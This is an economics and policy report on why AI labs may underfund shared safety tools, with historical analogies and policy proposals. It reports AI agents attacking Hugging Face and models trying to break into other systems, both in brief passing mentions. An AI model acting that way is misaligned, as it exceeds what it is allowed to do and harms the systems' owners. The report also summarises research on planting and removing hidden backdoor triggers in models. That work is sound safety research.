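These grades reflect the experts' opinions of what companies do, not how much the companies spend. A lab with a large research programme could still get a D because the panel found its strategy unconvincing. Some panellists doubted that interpretability and monitoring models' written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". If they are right, a bigger budget for such work might improve safety less than its size suggests.

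### What a share leaves out

The share of its research that a lab devotes to safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety research. The table shows a hypothetical lab's research budget.

| Work | Share of budget | Safety on a narrow definition? | Safety on a broad definition? | Useful to other firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and evaluation tools | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes, after any refitting |
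| Filters for the lab's own chatbot | 5% | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Training on human feedback | 12% | No | Yes | The method is, but not the trained model |
| Other research | 80% | No | No | Sometimes |

This lab could truthfully say that it spends 8% or 20% of its budget on safety, but only 3% goes to general-purpose safety tools. If it moved two percentage points of its budget from those tools to its chatbot filters, its spending on the tools would fall by two thirds, but both safety figures would stay the same. Any rule requiring a minimum share for safety would have to account for such shifts.

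The figures for computing power and staff don't separate work on shared tools from work on products. Counts of papers can separate them roughly, by topic, but much of the labs' work doesn't appear in papers. So there is no good estimate of how much labs spend on shared tools, which in theory they are most likely to neglect.

Even an exact figure for past safety spending would not show what the next dollar would achieve. Estimating that requires putting a value on the harm that safety research could prevent and working out how much of it each extra dollar would prevent. Charles Jones has concentrated on the value of avoiding harm, and Li Gan on what extra computing could achieve.

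### Jones's estimate

Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculated that the United States should spend between 1% and 8% of its GDP each year on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. A pseudonymous forum writer, Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarised the calculation and compared it with actual spending. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten.)

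Jones started from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Many AI researchers think that the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones found that very large spending was justified even in a "selfish" case that counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify spending even more.

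Impatient_Longtermist estimated that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The lower figure is roughly 1% of American GDP, or about $290 billion. The upper figure is about $1.5 trillion, which is closer to 5% of GDP than 8%. The 2024 total is out of date, since Anthropic alone may now spend more than that every quarter on computing for safety. But even if total spending were now ten times as high, the lower recommendation would still be almost 300 times larger.

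The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which may not be possible at any level of spending. By a rough calculation, lowering the risk by one percentage point for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. Spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years would total about $2.9 trillion, so it would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.09 percentage points.

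The next $100 million would have to achieve much less to be worth spending, lowering the chance of everyone dying by only about 3 in 100 million. This is a strong argument that spending was too low in 2024, if the risk was real and there were still useful projects to pay for. It is a much weaker argument for spending $290 billion immediately. That would be nearly $800 million a year for each of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found, and returns would probably fall long before spending reached that level.

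A commenter on the forum objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. By that comparison, the money would do more good in global health, where its effects are also more certain. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was doing a government-style cost-benefit analysis, which counts only American lives over the next 20 years.

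If that is the right way to count, the estimate suggests that society spends too little on AI safety as a whole. It doesn't show that AI companies should provide the money, or that the money should go to tools that many companies can use.

### Gan's estimate

Gan modeled how an AI lab should divide its computing power, taking the total as given. In the model, the lab starts with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and people may permanently lose control of it in that time.

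Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later risk by e^−S. Adding about 0.7 to S therefore halves the risks still to come. If the lab devotes a share s of its computing power to safety, each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½·√(s / 5%))

to the stock. The first ½ stands for what the lab learns without using any computing power specifically for safety, for instance from studying models already in use. The square root means that extra computing helps less and less. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

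Gan then supposed that a regulator would let customers lose 11.5% of the value of those 18 months of services, or about two months' worth. If the lab uses this allowance to raise safety's share of its computing power to a constant 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does more of the safety work early. Gan's best schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5% once the AI is halfway through its progress. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. Moving computing power to safety early also takes less from customers, because the lab has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

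Larger sacrifices by customers bring further gains, but much smaller ones:

| Value of services that customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Average reduction for each further 10% given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 21 points |
| 34.5% | 36% | 7 points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 2 points |

The last column comes close to measuring the benefit of spending one more dollar. But Gan chose the 11.5% rather than deriving it. Finding the best amount also requires deciding how many lost services are worth accepting for each point of reduction in risk. If the figures in the table were right, giving up the first 11.5% would be an easy decision, and going from 34.5% to 69.1% would be harder.

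### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of the model's inputs are assumptions or other people's judgements, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and a judgement that stricter safety rules would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40% all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the beginning and calculated from this how productive safety research must be, which gives the 0.086 in the formula. The model therefore shows what follows if the 40% judgement is right, but doesn't test whether safety research works.

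Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, which the same early safety work lowers to 14%. With a starting risk of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2.6%. In both cases, extra safety research removes about half of the total danger added up over the whole period. The 25% case isn't independent support for the first result, because Gan assumed that the pause would be proportionally as effective as before.

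The starting shares are also assumptions. Under Gan's division of computing power, 5% of the total is about 9% of the computing power used for research, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported. A lab that starts from a lower share would gain more from the first extra unit, because the square root rises fastest near zero.

Other inputs change the results more. With constant shares, when customers have given up 11.5% of the value, the chance of catastrophe ranges from 45% to 65%, depending on how quickly the value of extra services to customers declines. If it declines quickly, the lab can take a lot of computing power from customers before they lose much. In the baseline, the danger ends after 18 months. If it continues, the chance of catastrophe is still above 99% with the constant 14.8% share.

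The lab could also take the computing power from capability research. In the baseline this adds less than one percentage point to the best reduction, but it adds 8.5 points if capability research starts with 65% of all computing power and the lab cannot use that computing to serve customers later. Gan calculated that when capability research starts with more than 64%, slowing it becomes the cheaper way to pay for safety, however much computing customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so its research share could be below 64%.

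A regulator could choose a reasonable division without knowing exactly how productive safety research is. In ten of the thirteen cases Gan tested, fixing the shares in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best choice on the same list of options. In the other three, safety research also made models more capable, and fixing the shares raised the chance by as much as 5.9 points at the 11.5% budget. So it matters whether work labelled as safety also speeds up capability, the kind of overlap Anthropic had to decide how to count.

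Gan's model has only one lab, so no rivals can use its safety knowledge. If other labs could use that knowledge at little extra cost, the same computing power would make more models safer, and it would be worth giving up more services for safety research. On the other hand, in Gan's separate model of a race, labs respond to better safety research by moving faster, which cancels some of the benefit.

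## What happened to shared safety inventions in other industries?

Gan had to assume how much safety research achieves, because AI has produced few results to measure, but older industries have longer records. Inventors of medical instruments, car parts, internet software and energy technology also had to decide whether to pay for work that would help other people, and historians and economists have traced some of what happened next.

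### The forceps and the seat belt

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved blades that grip a baby's head during a difficult birth. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed them in the early 1600s, when the alternatives included caesarean sections that often killed the mother. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under cloths during births.

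The Chamberlens developed the forceps with their own money and earned money by using them on their own patients. It is hard to say how much they earned from the forceps. Hugh Chamberlen made a great fortune, but Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past* dates this to the years after he translated a leading French textbook, so the forceps may not have been the only reason patients chose him.

The family also tried to sell the secret. In 1670 Hugh took it to Paris and tried to prove its value by delivering the baby of a very small woman with rickets. He failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. In the 1680s the Chamberlens sought a patent and offered the secret to other English practitioners, both without success, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series about inventions. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition to the House of Commons that was found with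 the hidden instruments. The petition implied that the family would reveal its method for money. The Science Museum Group thinks Hugh finally sold the secret to a Dutch obstetrician in 1692.

Arrow's paradox about selling information fits this history well. Buyers could not judge the forceps without seeing them, and the one demonstration in Paris went terribly. If Parliament had bought the secret, the family would have been paid and every practitioner could have used the forceps.

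The secrecy caused an unknown number of deaths. It ended after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar device and demonstrated it in public in 1723. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard within a decade, but the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* describes a slower spread, in which forceps were common knowledge by the 1730s but not used extensively until later.

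Volvo, by contrast, paid to develop the three-point seat belt, patented it and let other manufacturers use the design free. Volvo Cars says the death of a relative in a crash gave its president a personal reason to want a better belt. In 1958 the company hired an aircraft engineer, Nils Bohlin, to improve on belts whose buckles sat over the ribs and could injure the organs beneath. He ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips and joined them low beside the seat, so that a driver could fasten both with one hand.

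It is unclear exactly when and why Volvo opened its seat belt patent. Volvo says it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision at around 1963. In a popular account, the company decided that the belt was worth more as a free life-saver than as a source of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that this wording came from a 2013 retrospective, not from Volvo's executives in 1959.

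Volvo may also have given up little income by letting rivals use its seat belt. Another three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office says in *Life-saving invention* that it was unsure whether Bohlin's was new enough to patent. Customers were sceptical at first, so rivals might not have paid much for it. Volvo could still use the belt to make its own cars safer, whereas the Chamberlens would have lost their main advantage if every midwife had owned forceps.

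Seat belts saved an estimated 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, according to official figures reproduced in Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Not all of these lives can be credited to Volvo's open patent. The figure includes older kinds of belt, and the American patent, issued in 1962, would have expired in 1979 under the rules of the time. Kahane, who produced the estimates for the US road-safety agency, says three-point belts arrived in American cars in the 1970s and laws requiring people to wear them followed in the 1980s. Most of the benefit therefore probably came when Volvo could no longer have charged royalties anyway.

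Private money paid for both inventions, so they are better evidence about sharing than about underinvestment.

### Radiation safety after the CT overdoses

A CT scanner combines X-rays taken from many angles into detailed pictures of the inside of the body. In October 2009, news broke that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, because it had set up its scanner incorrectly. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

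Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the scandal to test whether fear of a product leads its makers to invent safety features. They started with the 140 patent subclasses for radiation diagnostic equipment. Eight of these covered safety, such as shielding and control of the dose, and the other 132 served as the comparison group. Their estimate for the years 2005 to 2015 was

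(change in safety subclasses after 2010) − (change in other subclasses after 2010)

where each change is in the average number of patents per subclass per year. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all radiation equipment equally, such as a recession.

The safety subclasses gained 1.78 more patents a year than the others. Galasso and Luo calculated that the safety subclasses would have had about 1.63 a year without the scandal, so patenting was about 110% higher than it would have been. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2009, which makes it more believable that the trends would have stayed similar without the scandal.

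This comparison could exaggerate the rise, because many companies patented in both groups and may have moved researchers from one to the other. Galasso and Luo therefore tried two comparison groups that were less exposed to the scandal: equipment that doesn't use radiation, such as MRI scanners, and medical implants. With these groups, the estimated rise was between 56% and 87%. It fell to 36% when they used implants and excluded every company that patented in both groups, but this removed more than half of the safety patents.

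Hospitals supplied much of the money by buying new equipment. They became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, compared with a chest X-ray machine. Older Americans received about 20% fewer high-radiation scans, relative to other scans. A product's makers can therefore gain from selling a safer version even when the product is used less.

In response, the manufacturers added warnings and dose displays, which spread through shared standards set by their industry association. They also turned to iterative reconstruction, which starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. This method can cut the dose by up to 90%, but manufacturers had shelved it in the 1970s because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method.

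So part of the response relied on an idea researchers had developed decades earlier. An accident can make companies willing to pay for safety, but they can act quickly only if someone has already done the basic work. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, a scare could reduce innovation overall if there are few ways to make the product safer.

Manufacturers faced pressure from regulators as well as from fearful customers. MedImaging's *Three-Pronged Initiative to Reduce Unnecessary Radiation Exposure from Medical Imaging* reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, announced in 2010 that it planned to require safeguards on CT scanners, so some companies may have been preparing for new rules. The patent counts also don't show whether firms had previously invested too little. Before the scandal, about three quarters of the radiologists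 and emergency doctors in one survey underestimated the dose from a CT scan, so demand for safety was probably too low. Afterwards, some medical physicists worried that the public had become too frightened.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts information sent over the internet, including passwords. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read secret data from other people's computers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites estimates that between 24% and 55% of popular websites using this type of encryption were exposed. An unpaid volunteer had introduced the mistake in 2011. Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the software for free, but none took the time to review the code after its release.

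The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, a figure many accounts of Heartbleed repeat. Steve Marquess, who handled its money, wrote in an essay linked by Zeus News that it also did paid work for companies, though its revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. Customers almost always paid for something specific, such as a feature they needed. Hardly anyone paid it to review old code, improve security or manage releases, which would have helped every user.

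Marquess also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, because few people had the skills and most of the team had other jobs. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, and he thought it needed at least six. In the week after Heartbleed, about 200 members of the public donated roughly $9,000, which was not enough to pay for another full-time developer.

Thirteen large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, soon pledged at least $100,000 a year each for three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The total of $3.9 million was for several projects, including OpenSSL. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, which ran the fund, told Ars Technica that most companies agreed before he had finished asking, and that they should have done it three years earlier.

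Their eagerness suggests that free-riding was only part of the problem, since a company that was deliberately waiting for others to pay would probably have haggled. Many may not have known how few people maintained the software, which is closer to Bresnahan's problem of ignorance than to his problem of weak capture. But Zemlin asked them just after Heartbleed had shown how much damage neglect could do, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have said in 2011.

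The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Walden measured what happened next:

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| Known security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |
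| Average severity of those flaws (out of 10) | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–2016, then 4.2 in 2017–2019 |
| Automated tests of individual parts | 42 | 152 |

The jump in reported flaws was good news, because 86 of the 91 found between 2014 and 2016 were in code written before Heartbleed. The earlier count was low mostly because few people had looked. Most of the improvements that Walden measured were still in place at the end of 2019.

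Walden compared OpenSSL only with its own past, so he could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the publicity. Heartbleed also attracted hundreds of new contributors and more outside testing. The audit team that the fund paid for is credited with finding only one reported flaw, while Google's free testing service found at least nine. Paying the developers may have helped more than the audit, because someone had to fix the flaws that outsiders found.

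The fund was also temporary. OpenSSL (2023) said that sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire people, and that its main income since 2020 had come from support contracts. By 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time staff. Many customers wanted help with old versions or needed a certificate showing that their products met the FIPS security standard. The software stayed free, but the project sold support as a complementary service, which is broadly consistent with Teece's theory.

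### Spillovers from clean technology

None of these cases measures how much other inventors learned. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen tried to measure this for energy and cars in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (2013, updated 2017). They compared clean inventions, such as solar power and electric cars, with dirty ones that burn fossil fuels. Their data covered more than a million inventions from 1950 to 2005 and about 3 million later patent citations to them.

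Clean inventions received 43% more citations than dirty ones after adjustments for differences such as year and patent office. The gap was 49% in electricity and 35% in transport. It remained when the researchers excluded companies' citations of their own patents and citations added by patent examiners.

Inventors may cite more in some fields than in others, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also used a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It gives a citation more weight if it comes from an influential patent, and less if that patent cites many others. Clean inventions still scored higher. The researchers also found that a new invention added more to a company's stock-market value when it built on clean technology, so the extra citations probably reflect something useful.

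Researchers concluded that governments should subsidise clean research more than dirty research, as well as charging companies for pollution. The charge would address only the harm from pollution, not the benefit that others get from the research. Clean research received 43% more citations than dirty research, but that doesn't mean its subsidy should be 43% higher, because nobody knows how much a citation is worth.

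The gap seems to exist mainly because clean technologies are new. Other young fields, including information technology, robotics and nanotechnology, did about as well as clean technologies or better. Inventions that made fossil-fuel technology more efficient fell between the clean and dirty groups. An earlier version of the study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also attributed the gap to clean inventions having more general applications.

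This complicates the analogy with AI, because safety research could have large spillovers since it is new and widely useful, but so could capability research. A subsidy that moved researchers from petrol engines to solar panels would increase spillovers, while one that moved them from robotics to solar panels might not. Moving researchers from AI capabilities to AI safety could be more like the move from robotics. If so, the case for favouring safety would have to rest on the harm it prevents, or on evidence that companies can more easily profit from capability research.

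### How well these cases fit AI

Manufacturers of CT scanners had reasons to invest that AI companies may lack. A radiation overdose injures an identifiable patient, and investigators can find out who made the scanner. Hospitals fear lawsuits, and a new scanner needs FDA clearance before it can be sold in the United States. Many harms from AI are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. This difference matters more for harms such as the gradual spread of misinformation than for attacks like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which was easy to trace.

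Research summarised by Galasso and Luo suggests that liability for harm can encourage innovation. Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, those with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. When some states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell. But liability can also drive companies away. When suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a greater risk of lawsuits, they restricted sales, and innovation in implants dropped sharply.

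Frontier AI has one advantage over OpenSSL: it has few firms. The example of a safety tool at the beginning can show how much this matters. Suppose the firms are all the same size and each still bears only 20% of the harm from its own models. In a joint fund, the firms count the tool's benefit to all of them.

| Number of equal firms | Share of the tool's benefit that each counts | Total spending if they act separately ($ million) | Total spending through a joint fund ($ million) |
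|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 5% | 4 | 19 |
| 10 | 2% | 1 | 19 |
| 20 or more | 1% or less | 0 | 19 |

No firm would pay for the tool alone if it had thousands of users, as OpenSSL did. When only four firms use it, each has some reason to pay, and they can organise a joint fund more easily than a thousand firms could. But even the joint fund spends far less than the best level of $99 million, because it doesn't close the harm gap.

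The CT industry offers some support for this argument. Five companies dominated it, and after the scandal their safety patenting rose by 280%, compared with 110% for smaller firms and other inventors. The increase included companies whose scanners had not been involved. However, the large companies also had bigger research budgets and better ways to sell new equipment, so their market share may not explain the difference.

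When an industry has only a few firms, close competition between them can also make sharing less attractive. The companies that rescued OpenSSL sold chips, computers, online advertising and other products, and customers did not choose between them by comparing their encryption code. In a similar effort in March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave a total of $12.5 million to improve the security of open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). They all depend on that software and gain little by keeping improvements to it from one another, whereas a company has more to gain by withholding a safety method that attracts customers.

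## Which policies would raise investment in shared safety tools?

Most policy proposals either help pay for shared tools, which narrows the spillover gap, or make companies pay for the harm they cause, which narrows the harm gap. In the worked example, closing only one gap raised spending on the tool, but to less than a quarter of the best level.

### Public and charitable grants

Governments can avoid the spillover problem by paying for shared tools, as the UK did with Inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the fund awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It had over £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard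 AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers.

Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI promised not to influence the choice of projects and wanted outsiders to explore ideas that might not fit any one company's plans. The topics include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, which are close to the basic research Nelson expected firms to neglect.

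Grants are better suited to inventing tools than to maintaining them. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, a $40 million call for proposals from a charitable funder, offered money for, among other things, research projects that typically last 6 to 24 months. But developers have to adapt many safety tools to each new generation of models, and someone has to maintain the code. OpenSSL had a similar problem, because its customers paid for new features but rarely for maintenance. A public institute with permanent staff may therefore support a tool better than a series of grants.

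*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) proposed a much larger, government-backed Global Alignment Fund. Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research. He calculated that spending would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes contributed 1% of their government research budgets. His estimate of existing spending was rough and is now out of date, since Anthropic's computing for safety alone may cost about $400 million every six months. Several billion dollars a year would still be a large addition.

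It might be hard to spend that much well. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide award AI safety grants. They direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected this to pass $1 billion soon, which would average $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach researchers because there are so few grantmakers.

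Charities don't need to earn a profit, so they can pay for a tool despite either gap. But they follow their donors' priorities. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that its main donor, Good Ventures, decides not to support.

### A joint fund for the labs

Companies that would all use a tool could share its cost. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2023 it announced a research fund of "more than $10 million", with money from the four companies and from philanthropists (*Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*).

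The fund does not seem to have grown much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, still gives the total as over $10 million. By the rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on safety computing, that would cover four or five days. The Forum chose its second group of projects from more than 100 proposals, so researchers probably had more good ideas than the fund could pay for. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

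The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical reports and runs working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks. In February 2026 it posted an update on how its members share information about threats. These activities spread knowledge between companies, but the publications don't show how much safety work the members would have skipped otherwise.

Trout compared the Forum with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies created after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects plants, researches safety and gives each operator a report card. It relies mostly on peer pressure, backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licences. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to that regulator. Trout wrote that the Forum has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

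### Prizes for safer models

A funder can also pay for results instead of research. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse and Valet (2024) proposed that the EU set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. Companies, universities and other institutions could compete, using any method they liked. Each milestone would require a minimum level of performance as well as safety, so that a developer couldn't win with a model that is safe only because it never answers anything.

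The EU would need to know how large a reward developers require, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and Valet suggested this way of finding out:

1. Developers register for the competition, and the EU surveys some of them at random.
2. Each says what minimum reward it would need, and how much it would pay for an advanced computer chip.
3. The EU pairs developers that named similar rewards, and each has to buy a chip at the price its partner named.

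Suppose a developer needs €20 million and would pay €30,000 for a chip. If it asks for €40 million, its partner will probably be a developer with bigger plans, which might value a chip at €40,000. The first developer then overpays by €10,000.

That penalty would not deter a developer that hoped to raise the reward by millions, so the purchase would have to be much larger than a single chip. Rehse and Valet acknowledged that developers could also agree to name high figures, but they thought the EU should still risk paying too much because safe AI would be so valuable.

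Developers might also train for the test instead of making their models safer. If the EU checked only for forbidden words, for example, a model could learn to avoid those words and still give the same dangerous advice. Rehse and Valet therefore propose that many independent testers try to make each model misbehave. But their main example of a milestone is factual accuracy, which customers already pay for, so the EU could reward work that companies would have done anyway.

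It is also unclear how much the prizes would do for shared tools. The EU could require winners to release their models openly, but Rehse and Valet made this optional. Without that requirement, a winner could keep its method secret. A prize for a tool that works on several developers' models might do more to close the spillover gap. Even then, researchers would need money to do the work before they won, so prizes would favour large companies over universities.

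### Small models for outside researchers

Outside researchers often can't test interpretability tools on the best models because companies keep the models' internals private. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and be trained on the same data. Researchers could develop tools on the analog, and the lab could then transfer those tools to the large model.

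Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian cited experiments in which such transfers succeeded. In one, researchers gave small models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A correction learned on a model with half a billion parameters cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in models three and six times as large. Frontier models are far larger, though, and more complicated tools, such as sparse autoencoders, transfer less well.

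The estimated cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog of a frontier model is about $93,000, including $70,000 for 5,700 hours of training on one chip. This looks too low if the analog has to learn from all of the frontier model's data. At 400 trillion operations a second, the chip would process about 170 billion words or pieces of words in 5,700 hours. If the frontier model learned from 15 trillion, training the analog on all of them would cost about $6 million, which a frontier lab could still easily afford.

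The more serious objections are that competitors could study the analog to learn how the lab trained its main model, and that criminals could use it. Upadhyay and colleagues answered that the analog would be too weak to replace the main product, and that the lab could run a security check before releasing it. But a small model could still be dangerous if 5% of a future frontier model is enough to help an attacker.

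Some companies already support research of this kind voluntarily. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on openly released models, including two of its own. But a company that releases models by choice can stop doing so, and neither the credits nor a compulsory equivalent would pay researchers' salaries.

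### Liability, fines and standards

Courts and regulators can give companies more reason to invest in safety by making them pay for more of the damage they do. However, a company pays only for harm that somebody can trace to it, and it can't pay more than it has. A company with $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $100 billion.

Tsoy's model of one supplier and its customers shows why fines may do little for shared tools even when they make products safer. In the earlier example, ten businesses add their own safety training to a supplier's AI model until each reaches a target of 8. The table compares four policies, assuming that enforcement is perfect and that customers change their target only when a policy gives them a reason to.

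| Policy | Supplier's safety spending | Customers' safety spending | Safety level of each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 55 | 8 |
| Fines, or a minimum standard for products, that raise the target to 10 | 5.25 | 75 | 10 |
| A minimum standard of 25 for the supplier's model | 24 | 30 | 8 |
| Government pays half of the supplier's safety costs | 24 | 30 | 8 |
| Government pays a fifth of the customers' safety costs | 3 | 69 | 8.9 |

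Spending here includes any part that the government pays. With fines or a product standard, customers do all of the extra work separately, because the supplier's reward for helping them depends on what it costs them to do the work themselves, not on how safe they want to be. Subsidising customers makes their own work cheaper, so they will pay the supplier less to replace it. The products become safer, but the supplier does less of the shared work. (The last row assumes that doubling the safety level halves the avoidable cost of accidents.)

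A minimum standard for the supplier's model directly increases the shared safety work. But it turns the supplier's gain of 2.25, relative to doing no safety work, into a loss of 4. Tsoy warned that a very strict standard could drive a supplier out of the market.

A subsidy to the supplier avoids that problem. It costs the government 12, but the supplier gains 5.75 and its customers gain 12.5. The government could tax both groups to recover the full 12 and still leave each better off. Tsoy suggested paying for part of the subsidy with such taxes. In this example, though, the subsidy reduces duplicated work without making anyone's product safer. It would make products safer only if customers had already stopped adding their own training.

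The results depend on the details of the model, which leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy noted that weak safety rules could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had one supplier and one customer.

### The White House accord

Independent audits could give companies a reason to fix problems before they cause harm. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of protection that each company agreed to set up:

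- controls that monitor its models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by models to break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, and Gan noted that companies don't have to publish their audit results.

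Companies would probably run most of these checks on their own models with their own tools. The accord could still increase demand for general-purpose tools, because an auditor with several clients would want software that runs on all of their models. The regular meetings could also lead to shared tests. But a company that chooses its own auditor and keeps the results private can avoid a demanding test without paying a fine.

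### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the main proposal for closing both gaps at once. It can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Trout argued that an insurer with a lot of money at stake can more than offset this by inspecting its customers, charging risky ones more, refusing to cover those that ignore its rules, and researching ways to prevent accidents.

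Trout would require only the few most advanced AI developers to buy insurance, with cover of about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes. The developers could not use a "captive", an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm, because the firm would then be insuring itself. Based on conversations with insurers, he expected that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of 6 to 10% of that amount. There would probably be no market for cover much above $500 million.

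The government would therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If the labs failed to agree, the government would make ordinary insurers create a joint association to insure them. Either way, one insurer would probably cover all the frontier labs.

Trout expected this insurer to fund shared safety research for three reasons. First, it would be a monopoly, so no rival could win its customers with a lower price after it had paid to make them safer. Second, a method that works on every lab's models would reduce claims from all of them. Third, as a mutual, it could borrow engineers from the labs and return any savings to them. Requiring labs to join would in effect require them to invest in safety research together.

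Suppose four labs each have $2 billion of cover, and a new tool would cut each lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer covering one lab would save an expected $2 million a year in claims, and a joint insurer covering all four would save $8 million. If each catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, society would save an expected $400 million a year, so even the joint insurer's savings would be only 2% of the total benefit. The mandate would therefore give the insurer a reason to consider the tool's benefits to all four labs, but most of the potential damage would remain uninsured.

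A higher limit would narrow the harm gap but make insurance more expensive. Trout thought the limit didn't need to cover all possible damage, because companies' safety efforts probably stop increasing beyond a certain level of liability. He had no data on this for AI.

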